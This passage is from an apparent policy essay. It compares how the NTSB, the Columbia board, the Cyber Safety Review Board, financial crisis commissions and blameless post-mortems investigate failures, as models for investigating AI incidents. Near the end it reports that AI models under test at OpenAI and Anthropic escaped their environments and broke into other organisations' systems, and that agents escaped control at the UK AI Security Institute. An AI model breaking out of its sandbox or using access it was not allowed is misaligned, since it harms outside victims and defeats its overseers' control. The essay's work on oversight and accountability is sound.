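The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. It cannot employ an expert on every engine, ship and signalling system, so it borrows experts from organisations it designates as parties.

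By law, the FAA is a party to every aviation investigation and the Coast Guard to every marine one. The investigator-in-charge decides whom else to invite, and participation is a privilege reserved for those with technical knowledge that the investigators need. At the first meeting at the scene, everyone signs a roster and states their employer and usual role, and the NTSB turns away lawyers, insurers, representatives of claimants, journalists and most executives. It also excludes outside consultants except in extremely rare cases, because it wants people who know their own company's product first-hand.

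Those who remain sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. They acknowledge that they must follow the investigators' directions and must not withhold relevant information. They also certify that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation, and they give up the right to claim in court that information they received through the investigation is privileged. Staff of federal regulators and representatives of foreign governments do not have to sign.

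The investigator-in-charge then divides people into groups, each under an NTSB chair. Group members must tell the chair immediately about anything they find. Before they leave the scene, they all sign the same field notes, and a member who still disagrees about a fact writes the objection next to it. The chair later drafts a factual report and shows it to the group, but doesn't need its consent to finish the report.

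During the investigation, party representatives may share information with colleagues outside it only if the investigator-in-charge approves. The party system is meant partly to let manufacturers fix dangerous parts quickly, so a company may warn its staff or customers once the investigator has approved the message. Nobody from a party may comment publicly on the probable cause until the board members have adopted the final report.

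The parties leave the process when fact-gathering ends and analysis begins. They may submit proposed findings, but the NTSB's staff analyse the evidence independently, and then either the staff or the members adopt a conclusion. A party can lose its place earlier if it withholds information, ignores instructions or talks to the press.

If these rules had applied to the Hugging Face breach, they would have reversed the relationship between OpenAI and METR. The investigator would have set the scope and demanded the data. OpenAI's engineers would have helped to interpret the data, signed a record of what they had seen, and left before anyone discussed the cause.

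### Conflicts of interest among the parties

The companies that can help most are often the ones that victims' families will sue. RAND, a research institute, raised this problem in *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study commissioned by the NTSB. RAND concluded that the parties' exposure to lawsuits could compromise an investigation, or appear to, especially after a major accident. It also found that the NTSB's staff were overworked and had too little training, which makes the conflict of interest worse. If an investigator doesn't know the machine well enough to object, a manufacturer's engineer may be able to influence the inquiry without lying, by suggesting one test rather than another or explaining an odd reading in the way that suits the company. RAND wanted the NTSB to keep the party system but add independent expertise from places such as government laboratories and universities.

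Defenders of the system reply that only manufacturers have the drawings, the test results and the people who remember why a part was shaped the way it was. An investigation that excluded them would be slower and might well reach the wrong conclusion.

Parties with opposed interests also watch each other. After USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing argued that the evidence pointed towards the pilots' use of the rudder, while the pilots' union suspected the rudder system. Boeing took part in the investigation throughout, but after more than four years the NTSB rejected its argument and concluded that the rudder had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the pilot's command.

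In a more recent case, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. Boeing was a party to the investigation, as was the FAA, which the law requires to be included. The NTSB still found that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed to the accident.

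That is good evidence that a party can't easily talk its way out of blame for a famous accident, but weaker evidence about the other reports. Staff completed 1,350 aviation reports under delegated authority in 2025, and few of them probably drew attention from reporters or senators. If manufacturers do shape findings, they probably do it in those reports, because nobody would notice.

The Boeing case also showed that a promise to withhold nothing covers only what a company has kept. In March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to the Senate that Boeing had not supplied the names of the employees on the door team. Boeing supplied them soon afterwards, but by then it had recorded over its security footage of the work. Boeing said it normally kept video for 30 days. A party system for AI would therefore need Kara's proposed rule on preserving data.

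The party system also relies heavily on having several parties with different interests. The Hugging Face breach would have supplied two, since Hugging Face had every reason to ask about OpenAI's safeguards. But many AI incidents will happen entirely inside one developer, and the only party would be the company under investigation. RAND's remedy matters much more in such cases. The NTSB's near-ban on outside consultants makes sense when the airline, the engine maker and the union can check each other's accounts, but copying it for AI would be a mistake.

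### How Tesla lost its place

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, steered itself into a damaged highway barrier while its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. The driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB made Tesla a party to the investigation because Tesla understood the software and could read the car's data.

A week after the crash, Tesla published its own account of the data, saying that Autopilot had been on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. In April it said that the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention to the road. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chair, called Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and the agency announced on 12 April that it had revoked Tesla's party status for releasing information before investigators had checked it. Tesla said that it had chosen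 to withdraw because the NTSB barred it from speaking publicly about Autopilot for more than a year, and it accused the agency of caring more about headlines than safety.

Tesla had a point about the delay, since a company that knows something useful to other drivers shouldn't have to withhold it until the final report. But the party rules already let a company send safety information with the investigator's approval, and Tesla mostly used its public statements to assign blame.

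In February 2020 the NTSB reported that Autopilot had steered the car off course because of the system's limitations. The driver had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB also found that Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers' attention had contributed. The early statements had been right about the driver's inattention but had left out what Tesla could have done about it.

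The NTSB completed the investigation without Tesla, its most knowledgeable party, and reached conclusions that Tesla would not have written. It could still compel evidence, and Tesla's expulsion applied only to this investigation. Expulsion is a credible threat only if investigators can continue without the expelled party, which would be harder with a frontier AI model. In an earlier Tesla investigation, the NTSB had needed the company's own software to turn a car's stored data into readable measurements, and an AI developer would have even more control over its model and logs.

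The case also showed that the penalty works best on companies that expect to need the NTSB's goodwill again. Boeing and the large airlines deal with its investigators constantly. In 2024, when Boeing shared investigative information with reporters, the NTSB kept it as a party but cut off its access to information from the inquiry. Tesla was newer to these investigations and had a product to defend in public. AI developers today look more like Tesla, although that could change if a board investigated them often enough. Tesla itself is still dealing with the NTSB, which opened an investigation into another fatal Tesla crash, in Texas, in June 2026, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates*.

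### Investigating the government that appoints the board

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA was responsible for the helicopter routes and air traffic control, so one federal agency had to investigate two others, the Army and the FAA.

Within six weeks, before its final report, the NTSB warned the FAA that one helicopter route left too little separation from planes using one of the runways. It issued urgent recommendations, which the transportation secretary acted on at once. It later held a 33-hour hearing over three days, and it finished the investigation in early 2026. The final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026). A bill before Congress that March would have required the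 transportation and defence departments and the FAA to address them.

Presidential appointees evidently can criticise federal agencies at length and in public. But this was an easier test than it looks, because the collision happened nine days into President Trump's second term and the administration had inherited the unsafe arrangement of the airspace. A finding against a decision the president had made personally would be much riskier for the members who signed it, and they have had less protection since 2025.

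In May 2025, while the collision investigation was under way, the White House emailed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, to say his position was ending immediately. The statute allowed the president to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but the email gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*.

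In March 2026 the White House also fired Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the lead member at the scene of the collision. Funk (2026), in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*, reported that the White House accused Inman of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the allegations. The White House did not complain about a finding in either case, and members who behave badly should be removable. But a member deciding whether to vote for an awkward conclusion can't be sure that the next firing won't be over a finding.

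Inman's departure left three members, the minimum for a quorum. The board soon gained a fourth, John DeLeeuw, an executive at American Airlines. The jet in the Washington collision had been flying under an American Airlines flight number, though the board had already finished that case. DeLeeuw's appointment illustrates the trade-off between expertise and independence that any specialist board makes, since people who understand airlines have usually worked for one.

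Brown sued and lost. His lawyers argued in Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) that the removal was illegal and damaged the board's investigations. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling formally covered only that commission, but that the Court reasoned that the president must be able to remove anyone who wields executive power. On 31 October 2026 a federal district court applied the same reasoning to the NTSB. It also dismissed a second suit, in which Brown had tried to recover his seat from DeLeeuw (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Brown v. Deleeuw*).

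A higher court may yet disagree, and the NTSB is unusual among investigators because it also hears appeals from pilots and others against the FAA's decisions about their certificates. It received 284 such cases in 2025. The Supreme Court counts judging cases inside an agency as executive power, so the argument for protecting members might be stronger for a board that only investigates. I would not have a statute depend on that argument, though, because an AI board would need to compel evidence from companies, and the Court also described carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power.

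 Anyone drafting such a law should assume that the president will be able to dismiss the members.

Congress has other ways to protect an investigation. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules and supermajority votes, which would give the Senate or the minority party some influence over a board. But under a quorum rule, a president could stop a report by dismissing members until too few remain to vote on it, and a supermajority rule would let a minority block a finding. Relying on the staff would probably be safer. Besides an automatic trigger for opening cases, a law could require career investigators to publish their factual record by a fixed date, whether or not the members have voted. This safeguard could still fail, since the decision in *Slaughter* may also weaken civil servants' job protections.

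### The Columbia board and its rewritten charter

An investigation can also begin under the control of the organisation at fault and later become independent of it. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated an investigation board the same day. He could do this because NASA had written a plan for such a board after losing the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The plan reserved most of the seats for the holders of particular posts, chiefly military and transport officials whose regular job was handling safety or accidents. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired the board.

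The board was set up quickly, but NASA had also written its charter. The first version tied the board closely to NASA's procedures and staff, and required it to report to the administrator of the agency it was investigating. Members of Congress from both parties objected within days. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said the wording did not guarantee the board's independence, and some Democrats wanted a presidential commission instead.

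O'Keefe revised the charter more than once in the following weeks, and the board gained its own staff and control over its report. Gehman also pressed NASA to remove managers who had made decisions during the flight from the teams supporting the investigation, and NASA eventually did. The board grew to 13 members as outsiders joined, including the physicist Douglas Osheroff and the former astronaut Sally Ride. It also took advice from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied the *Challenger* disaster.

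The board still depended on NASA in some ways. NASA paid for the investigation and put the outside members on its payroll, which exempted the board from a law on open meetings and let it question witnesses in private. About 400 NASA engineers supported the board's own staff of more than 120. Yet the board's final report, in August 2003, was severe. The board traced the physical cause to a piece of foam that had struck the wing during launch, and concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

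A board that starts with poor terms can therefore still do good work, but the *Columbia* board had unusual advantages. Seven people had died on live television, Congress controlled NASA's budget, and Gehman could have embarrassed NASA badly by resigning. Outside reviewers of an AI company's near miss have little of this leverage, so they would do better to settle the terms before they start.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

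Computing has had one official body that resembled an accident board. The US Department of Homeland Security launched the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, on President Biden's orders, to examine serious cyber incidents and recommend improvements. Its members were about fifteen senior people from federal agencies and technology companies, not career investigators. They served part time while keeping their usual jobs, and a small staff at the department supported them.

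The board thus had expertise that no new agency could have hired, but also many conflicts of interest, which it handled by recusal. When it examined how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service in 2023, its deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, stood aside because Google competes with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity expert, acted as deputy chair instead. Recusal can handle one conflicted member at a time, but it would work less well on an AI board. A handful of AI developers compete with, invest in or supply one another, so an incident at one of them could disqualify half the people with the expertise to investigate it.

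The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. Microsoft cooperated, but the board's April 2024 report was still harsh. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The board also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. At the time of the report, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the cryptographic key that let them in. The report is the best evidence from computing that a panel with industry members can be blunt about a powerful company, though Microsoft would have found it awkward to refuse to cooperate because the victims included senior US officials.

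The board was weaker in its choice of cases. Biden's order required it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies through compromised software. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board never reviewed the attack. It started instead with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. A full inquiry into SolarWinds would have had to examine the government's own defences, and officials from several of the agencies concerned sat on the board. Whatever the reason, nobody outside the executive branch could make the board take the case.

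Benjamine Huffman, the acting homeland security secretary, dismissed the members by memo in January 2025, on the day of Trump's inauguration. They had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* describes the dismissal as part of cost-cutting and an effort to refocus the department on national security. Four Democratic senators asked for the board's return, arguing that its loss harmed cyber defences in government and business.

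Lawmakers were still proposing a new cyber and AI review board in November 2026, which suggests that the old one had not been restored in any useful form. An executive order had created the old board, so no statute prevented its dismissal. The NTSB lost two members in the same period but kept investigating, because it had a permanent staff, a budget from Congress and a legal duty to finish its cases.

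## Using appointed commissioners or the regulator itself, as financial inquiries do

Banking has no accident board. After a bank or a whole financial system fails, governments usually appoint a commission or let the regulator investigate a failure that happened under its own supervision. Both methods have produced good accounts of what happened, but they have done worse at deciding whose policies were to blame, because the answer has tended to suit whoever picked the investigators.

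### Ten seats and a rule for subpoenas

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009 to find the causes of the crisis that had begun two years earlier. The U.S. Congress' *Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 2009* (2009) gave four party leaders the power to appoint the commission's ten members. Democrats Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, and Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, appointed three each. The Republican leaders, Mitch McConnell and John Boehner, appointed two each. Reid and Pelosi jointly chose the chair, Phil Angelides, a former treasurer of California, and the Republican leaders chose the vice chair, Bill Thomas, a former congressman.

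The law that created the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission barred members of Congress and federal, state and local government employees from serving on it. The law called for prominent people with experience in fields such as banking, economics and housing, but set no rule on financial ties or past jobs. According to the BLS Library Blog (2009), the members included Heather Murren, a retired Merrill Lynch director, and Keith Hennessey, an economic adviser to President George W. Bush. Merrill had nearly collapsed in the crisis, and Hennessey had worked on the government's response to it. Another member, Brooksley Born, had warned about derivatives as a regulator in the 1990s.

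The commission could subpoena witnesses and documents, but neither party could do so alone. A subpoena needed either the agreement of the chair and vice chair or a majority vote that included at least one commissioner appointed by a Republican leader. The chair and vice chair also had to hire the staff jointly.

Subpoena power didn't guarantee usable evidence. In June 2010 the commission subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, which had answered earlier requests with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 billion pages of data. An AI developer could just as easily overwhelm investigators with agent transcripts. The commission was in a weaker position with the government. The law required every federal agency to provide information on request, but President Obama issued a signing statement that limited his administration's duty to comply.

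The commission had 19 months and a budget of a little under $10 million. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of public hearings. Congress had given it 22 topics, from short-selling to executive pay, and had also asked it to explain the collapse of every major institution that failed or needed a rescue. Terms of reference that long push investigators to say something about everything and make it harder to say which causes mattered most. The report also came too late to inform Congress's main reform of financial regulation, the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed in July 2010.

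### Six votes to four

Six members made a quorum, and Reid and Pelosi had appointed six. Because the law set no special rule for adopting the report, their appointees could approve it with no Republican present, although they could not have subpoenaed documents that way. Hennessey's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission op-ed* lists all six as supporters of the majority report, which came out on 27 January 2011. All four Republican appointees dissented.

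A majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis could have been avoided. They blamed widespread failures of regulation and corporate governance, excessive borrowing, ill-prepared policy makers, and breaches of ethics at all levels.

Three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, thought this list was too long. "Not everything that went wrong during the financial crisis caused the crisis," they wrote in a statement quoted by Courthouse News. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, they set out ten causes they considered essential, beginning with a worldwide glut of cheap credit. They pointed out that European countries with different rules had also had housing bubbles and bank failures, so lax American regulation could not be the main explanation. This is a good argument against explaining the crisis by American policy alone, though several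 European banks failed partly because they had bought American mortgage securities.

The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote a separate 108-page dissent. He thought government housing policy had pushed lenders towards risky borrowers, and that the crisis would not have happened without it. He especially blamed the targets the government set for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

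| Possible cause | Majority (six members) | Hennessey and colleagues (three) | Wallison (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak regulation | Central, and avoidable | Too simple an explanation | Not the cause |
| Government housing policy | Contributed, but was not a primary cause | One factor among several | The essential cause |
| Cheap credit and foreign capital | Helped create the conditions | An essential cause | Could inflate a bubble, but doesn't explain so many bad loans |
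| Reckless mortgage lending | Central | An essential cause | A result of government policy |
| Derivatives | Contributed significantly | The bets mattered more than the instruments | Not shown to have caused the crisis |
| Failures inside financial firms | Poor governance, pay and ethics | Too much borrowing and too little cash | Secondary |

Some of these disagreements were about facts that the commission could check. Wallison relied on a count by a colleague, Edward Pinto, who classified about 27 million mortgages, roughly half of those in the country, as subprime or otherwise risky. His argument depended on these loans being alike, but the commission's staff tested the classification and found that many had performed far better than true subprime loans. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2% of Fannie and Freddie loans were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared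 with 28.3% of the loans that private firms had packaged into securities.

Other disagreements were about how to weigh causes that everyone accepted. PBS's *Financial crisis commission strikes some common ground* reported that the majority and the three-member dissent both faulted mortgage lenders and the process of turning mortgages into securities. More interviews could not have settled whether to call the lenders' behaviour a cause of the crisis or a symptom of cheap credit.

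### Did the appointments decide the findings?

If the members' conclusions had nothing to do with who appointed them, this split would have been unlikely, because only one of the 210 ways to choose six people from ten matches the six Democratic appointees. Party leaders may have produced the split by choosing loyal people who voted as their party wished, or by choosing experts whose sincere views they already knew.

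There is some evidence that commissioners were loyal to the party that appointed them. Republicans won the House in November 2010 and hoped to undo parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. Wallison emailed his fellow Republican commissioners, urging them not to undermine that effort in their separate statements. According to the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2011), who were defending the commission and had their own interest in the dispute, the Republican members issued a separate paper in December, and Wallison's dissent called the act "legislative overreach and unnecessary". None of the six Democratic appointees published even a partial dissent, which is surprising for a report that covered so much.

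The evidence of real disagreement is stronger than the vote suggests. The Republicans split, and three of the four declined to endorse the explanation that suited their party best. The rival positions existed before the commission held its first public hearing. In an op-ed, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas cited two Brookings Institution economists who in November 2009 had described three common narratives of the crisis, including the one Wallison later adopted. Experts kept arguing after the commission reported. R Street Institute's *Sizing Up the FCIC Report Five Years Later* (2016) describes a panel the think tank convened to weigh the majority report against the dissents.

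The appointments probably decided the main conclusion, mostly because party leaders knew what to expect from the people they chose. They had less effect on the evidence, which members of both parties used. The six-to-four split was itself harmful, because the majority didn't need to bargain for a seventh vote. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had five members from each party and reported unanimously, though partly by avoiding judgments about individuals. Party leaders don't have to choose the members. After Iceland's banks collapsed, its parliament appointed a judge, an ombudsman and an academic economist to its Special Investigation Commission.

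### From 298 words to a full report

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, and the British government put £45.5 billion into it. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, investigated whether anyone at the bank had broken its rules. In December 2010 the FSA announced in a 298-word statement that it would bring no further cases. Its chairman, Adair Turner, thought that a full report "would add little, if anything, to our understanding of what went wrong", according to UK Parliament's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* (2012).

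Members of Parliament disagreed, and within two weeks Turner had agreed to a public account that would cover the Financial Services Authority's (FSA's) own failings, though the FSA still wrote it. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) explains that the regulator's head of internal audit led the team that examined the bank's failure and the FSA's supervision. The enforcement staff who had handled the original case wrote the part on why the FSA had brought no charges. Both teams reported to Turner, who had become chairman only weeks before the bank failed and so had little of his own record to defend.

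The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that oversees financial policy, didn't want to rely only on the FSA's own account of RBS's failure. In May 2011 it named two outsiders, the former banker David Walker and the lawyer Bill Knight, to review the FSA's report. UK Parliament's *Independent review of Financial Services Authority Report on RBS* (2011) says that the committee's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, announced the review in agreement with the FSA. According to Mortgage Professional's *Treasury Committee forces FSA report into RBS failure*, no parliamentary committee had previously sent its own advisers into such a public body.

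Walker and Knight had full access to the FSA team and its information. They could ask it to make further inquiries, meet RBS and other interested parties, and take evidence from people whom the FSA had never consulted. The FSA paid for lawyers and accountants to help them. They also had to tell Parliament which of their suggestions had significantly altered the report and which the FSA had ignored, as Business Recorder's *Independent experts take control of RBS* (2011) reported. They could not write the report themselves or give a legal opinion on the decision to bring no charges.

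The FSA had a reason to listen to Walker and Knight because they could publish a list of its refusals. Mortgage Solutions' *TSC advisers pressured FSA to scrutinise role in RBS failure* (2011) lists five significant areas in which they pressed for changes. Two were the chief executive, Fred Goodwin, and RBS's board, and the other three concerned the FSA itself. The draft had evidently said least about the matters that could most hurt the FSA's leaders, and the reviewers asked for a fuller account of its board's part in setting policy, its response to RBS's disastrous purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and its reasons for investigating some matters and not others.

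British practice also lets people comment on criticism of them before it is published. After Goodwin's lawyers saw a draft, the FSA removed a statement that he had too little experience to run an international bank. According to the Independent's *Criticism of Sir Fred Goodwin removed from FSA report*, Knight told MPs about the cut and called it fair because the report contained no evidence for what amounted to a charge of incompetence. Readers might disagree with Knight, but without an outside reviewer they might never have heard of the deletion.

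In the finished report, the FSA was hard on itself, admitting that its supervisors had paid too little attention to whether banks had enough capital and ready cash, and had not challenged RBS enough. It also offered excuses, including political pressure for "light touch" regulation and mistaken beliefs about markets that most regulators shared. The FSA wrote that it could "arguably" have blocked the ABN AMRO takeover if it had been really determined. MPs on the Treasury Committee were less forgiving, concluding in 2012 that the FSA could and should have intervened. They called the failures a serious indictment of the FSA's leaders, whatever the pressures on them.

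The reviewers' terms did not cover the decision to bring no charges, which the people who had handled the case explained themselves. When the regulators later reported on another failed bank, HBOS, Parliament again appointed advisers. Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures* reports that this time the advisers prompted a senior barrister, Andrew Green, to be appointed to review the enforcement decisions separately. Green found that the FSA had been wrong to investigate only one HBOS executive. Nobody carried out a similar review of the FSA's enforcement decisions on RBS, so it remains unclear whether they were any better.

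### Four accounts of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), had supervised it. Michael Barr had been the Fed's vice chair for supervision for about eight months. Three days after the bank closed, he ordered a review that was in effect an investigation of his own department.

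Fed staff who had not directly supervised the bank conducted the review, according to its preface (Federal Reserve, 2023). They could read internal communications and interview colleagues, and they finished in less than seven weeks. The preface says that more time might have led to different conclusions. The Fed also released many supervisory documents that it normally keeps confidential, so outsiders could check the review against much of the evidence.

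Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first. It then criticised the Fed's supervisors, who had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not done enough about those they did find, according to the Federal Reserve (2023) announcement. Its fourth conclusion, the contentious one, was that looser rules and a gentler style of supervision had made supervisors less effective. Congress had told the Fed in 2018 to ease its rules for all but the largest banks, and Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, had done so. The review did not say that the old rules would have saved the bank. Stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to a passage in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

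Michelle Bowman, another member of the Fed's board, complained in a June 2023 speech that the review was the work of one board member, that the others had not seen it before publication, and that it relied on a small number of anonymous interviews (Federal Reserve, 2023). Anonymity may have made examiners more willing to describe pressure from above, but it left readers unable to judge who was complaining. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the blog bankregblog, called the review's most interesting conclusions its most nebulous.

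Two other official bodies examined the same failure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published preliminary findings on the same day as Barr. It found that the Fed had seen problems at the bank but had been too slow to move from warnings to firmer action. The Fed's inspector general reported in September 2023. This investigation did not need the agreement of any Fed official, because the law requires one whenever the failure of a Fed-supervised bank costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. The inspector general found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth, and that examiners should have looked harder at the danger from rising interest rates.

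In March 2026 Bowman, who now had Barr's old job, announced a new review by Starling, a consulting firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the firm as external and independent. But the Fed was Starling's client, Bowman had hired the firm, and in 2019 she had voted for the looser rules it would assess. Senators alleged in a letter that the firm was also closely connected to Quarles (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* that Starling's investigator, Stephen Scott, promised "facts, not politics".

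On the day Bowman announced the review, she said that the collapse "was really a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). Six months later she announced Starling's first findings, which agreed with her. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, that the looser rules had not delayed them, and that Quarles was not responsible.

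| Review | On the Fed's supervisors | On the looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fed staff under Barr, April 2023 | Missed the extent of the problems, then did too little | Made supervision less effective |
| GAO, from April 2023 | Saw problems but escalated too slowly | Not its main explanation |
| Inspector general, September 2023 | Did not adapt as the bank grew | Not its main explanation |
| Starling for Bowman, September 2026 | Knew or should have known by March 2022 | Did not delay supervisors |

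All four reviews found that the Fed's supervisors had done too little. An organisation that investigates itself can evidently still find fault with its own staff. The reviews disagreed on whether the Fed's leaders had made the staff timid. Barr's review and Starling's both described examiners who hesitated to act. Barr, a Democratic appointee, traced the hesitation partly to policy under Quarles, his Republican predecessor. Starling's review, conducted for a Republican appointee, cleared that policy and attributed the hesitation to a "long-standing culture of risk aversion" and to confusion about who could make decisions.

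This doesn't show that either review was dishonest, since both explanations could be partly true. But Bowman's published defence of Quarles is weak. She pointed out that he left the post in October 2021, before the bank's problems became most apparent, but rules and habits can outlast the official who introduced them. Her better argument is that supervisors had the power to act under the looser rules and didn't use it.

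The reviews also differed on why the run was so fast. Barr suggested that social media might have changed the speed of bank runs. Starling commissioned an analysis that found no evidence of this, because 96% of the relevant posts appeared after the failure had become inevitable. Investors may still have warned one another in private messages, which such an analysis wouldn't capture.

Outsiders could check Barr's review more easily than Starling's, although Starling's was the one called "independent". Barr's review came with its evidence, whereas the Fed did not release Starling's full report, and the firm said it could not share it without its client's permission. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes Starling's first findings as an assessment of the three earlier government reviews. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul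 after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bowman has already used the review, citing it in testimony on 30 November about her restructuring of bank supervision.

### What an AI inquiry could borrow

A commission like the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, would have the compulsory powers that METR lacked in the Hugging Face case, but it would probably get them too late. The financial crisis commission held its first public hearing almost eight months after it was created. By then an AI developer might have deleted its logs, so a law creating an AI commission should order the developer to preserve the logs and the model even before the commission's members are chosen.

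Party leaders would also be an odd choice to appoint the commissioners. Experts disagree about whether an AI agent that breaks out of a test does so because it has dangerous goals or because its engineers were careless, and that dispute doesn't follow party lines. If the seats were divided between Democrats and Republicans, every member could end up on the same side of the dispute, or it could become partisan. Congress could keep the subpoena rule, which worked well enough, and let scientific academies nominate some of the members. The commission would lose some political influence if party leaders felt they had no stake in it, but it would be more likely to debate the right questions.

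The power to refer people to prosecutors needs more caution. The 2009 law required the commission to report anyone it thought might have broken the law, which gave every banker who testified a reason to be guarded. The public gained little from this. The commission referred nine people to the Justice Department, and according to Senator Elizabeth Warren, none had been convicted by 2016.

A regulator's post-mortem is much faster but suits fewer AI failures. The Fed could finish in seven weeks because it already had years of examiners' notes on the bank. No US agency has a comparable file on an AI developer, so a federal review of the Hugging Face breach would have to get most of its evidence from OpenAI. The method makes more sense when a public body helped cause the incident, as when the UK's AI Security Institute lost control of agents it was testing. The institute's staff know best what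 happened, and Parliament could send two advisers to read all the evidence the staff read.

Legislators could try the same arrangement with an AI developer, letting it run the first investigation of an incident if it accepted two reviewers they chose. The reviewers would have full access and would have to publish every change the company refused to make. This would cost far less than a commission and could start within days. The reviewers should also be free to judge any decision not to discipline anyone, which Walker and Knight could not do. The FSA accepted its reviewers because it answered to Parliament and had already embarrassed itself. A developer would have less reason to agree, unless the committee making the request could also issue a subpoena.

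## Leaving it to the AI company, alone or with invited outsiders

When an AI system fails, its developer usually investigates first. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Each company investigated with its own staff and then invited METR to examine some of the evidence, although no law required it to. These cases are the best available evidence of how well an AI developer can investigate itself and how much a few invited outsiders can add.

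### The blameless post-mortem

After a serious outage, software engineers write a post-mortem. The author, usually someone who helped respond to the outage, drafts a timeline, describes the causes and the effects on users, and lists the repairs, with a person responsible for each. Colleagues who know the system check the draft, and a senior engineer or manager usually approves it. Most post-mortems stay internal, though the company may publish a shorter version for customers.

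In the 2010s, web companies such as Etsy and Google popularised the "blameless" post-mortem. Whoever writes one assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew at the time, refers to people by their roles, and asks why the mistake was easy to make. If an engineer wiped a database by mistyping a command, the writer would ask why a single command could do that.

Blameless post-mortems follow the same reasoning as aviation's no-blame rule. But an accident board works for the public, whereas the author, reviewers and most readers of a post-mortem have the same employer. A blameless post-mortem deliberately leaves out names, discipline and any judgement about negligence, and in practice it often leaves out management too. Engineers write about what they can repair, so they will readily propose another alarm, but few would write that the chief executive had set a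 reckless deadline. This does little harm when a website has been down for an hour. But after a break-in at another company, the victims will want to know who accepted the risk, and a blameless post-mortem leaves that out.

AI companies have adopted both the method and the vocabulary of the blameless postmortem. Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment built by an outside firm, Irregular, and got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two firms. Anthropic cited "a blameless postmortem culture" in promising to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This was generous to Irregular, but it stretched the term, which normally means not blaming individual employees. Anthropic also didn't say who at either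 firm should have checked the connection.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach has the same form. It refers to "responders", "on-call response staff" and "leaders", and ends with a long list of repairs. For most of them, OpenAI did not say publicly who is responsible or what the deadline is.

### Two investigations of the Hugging Face breach

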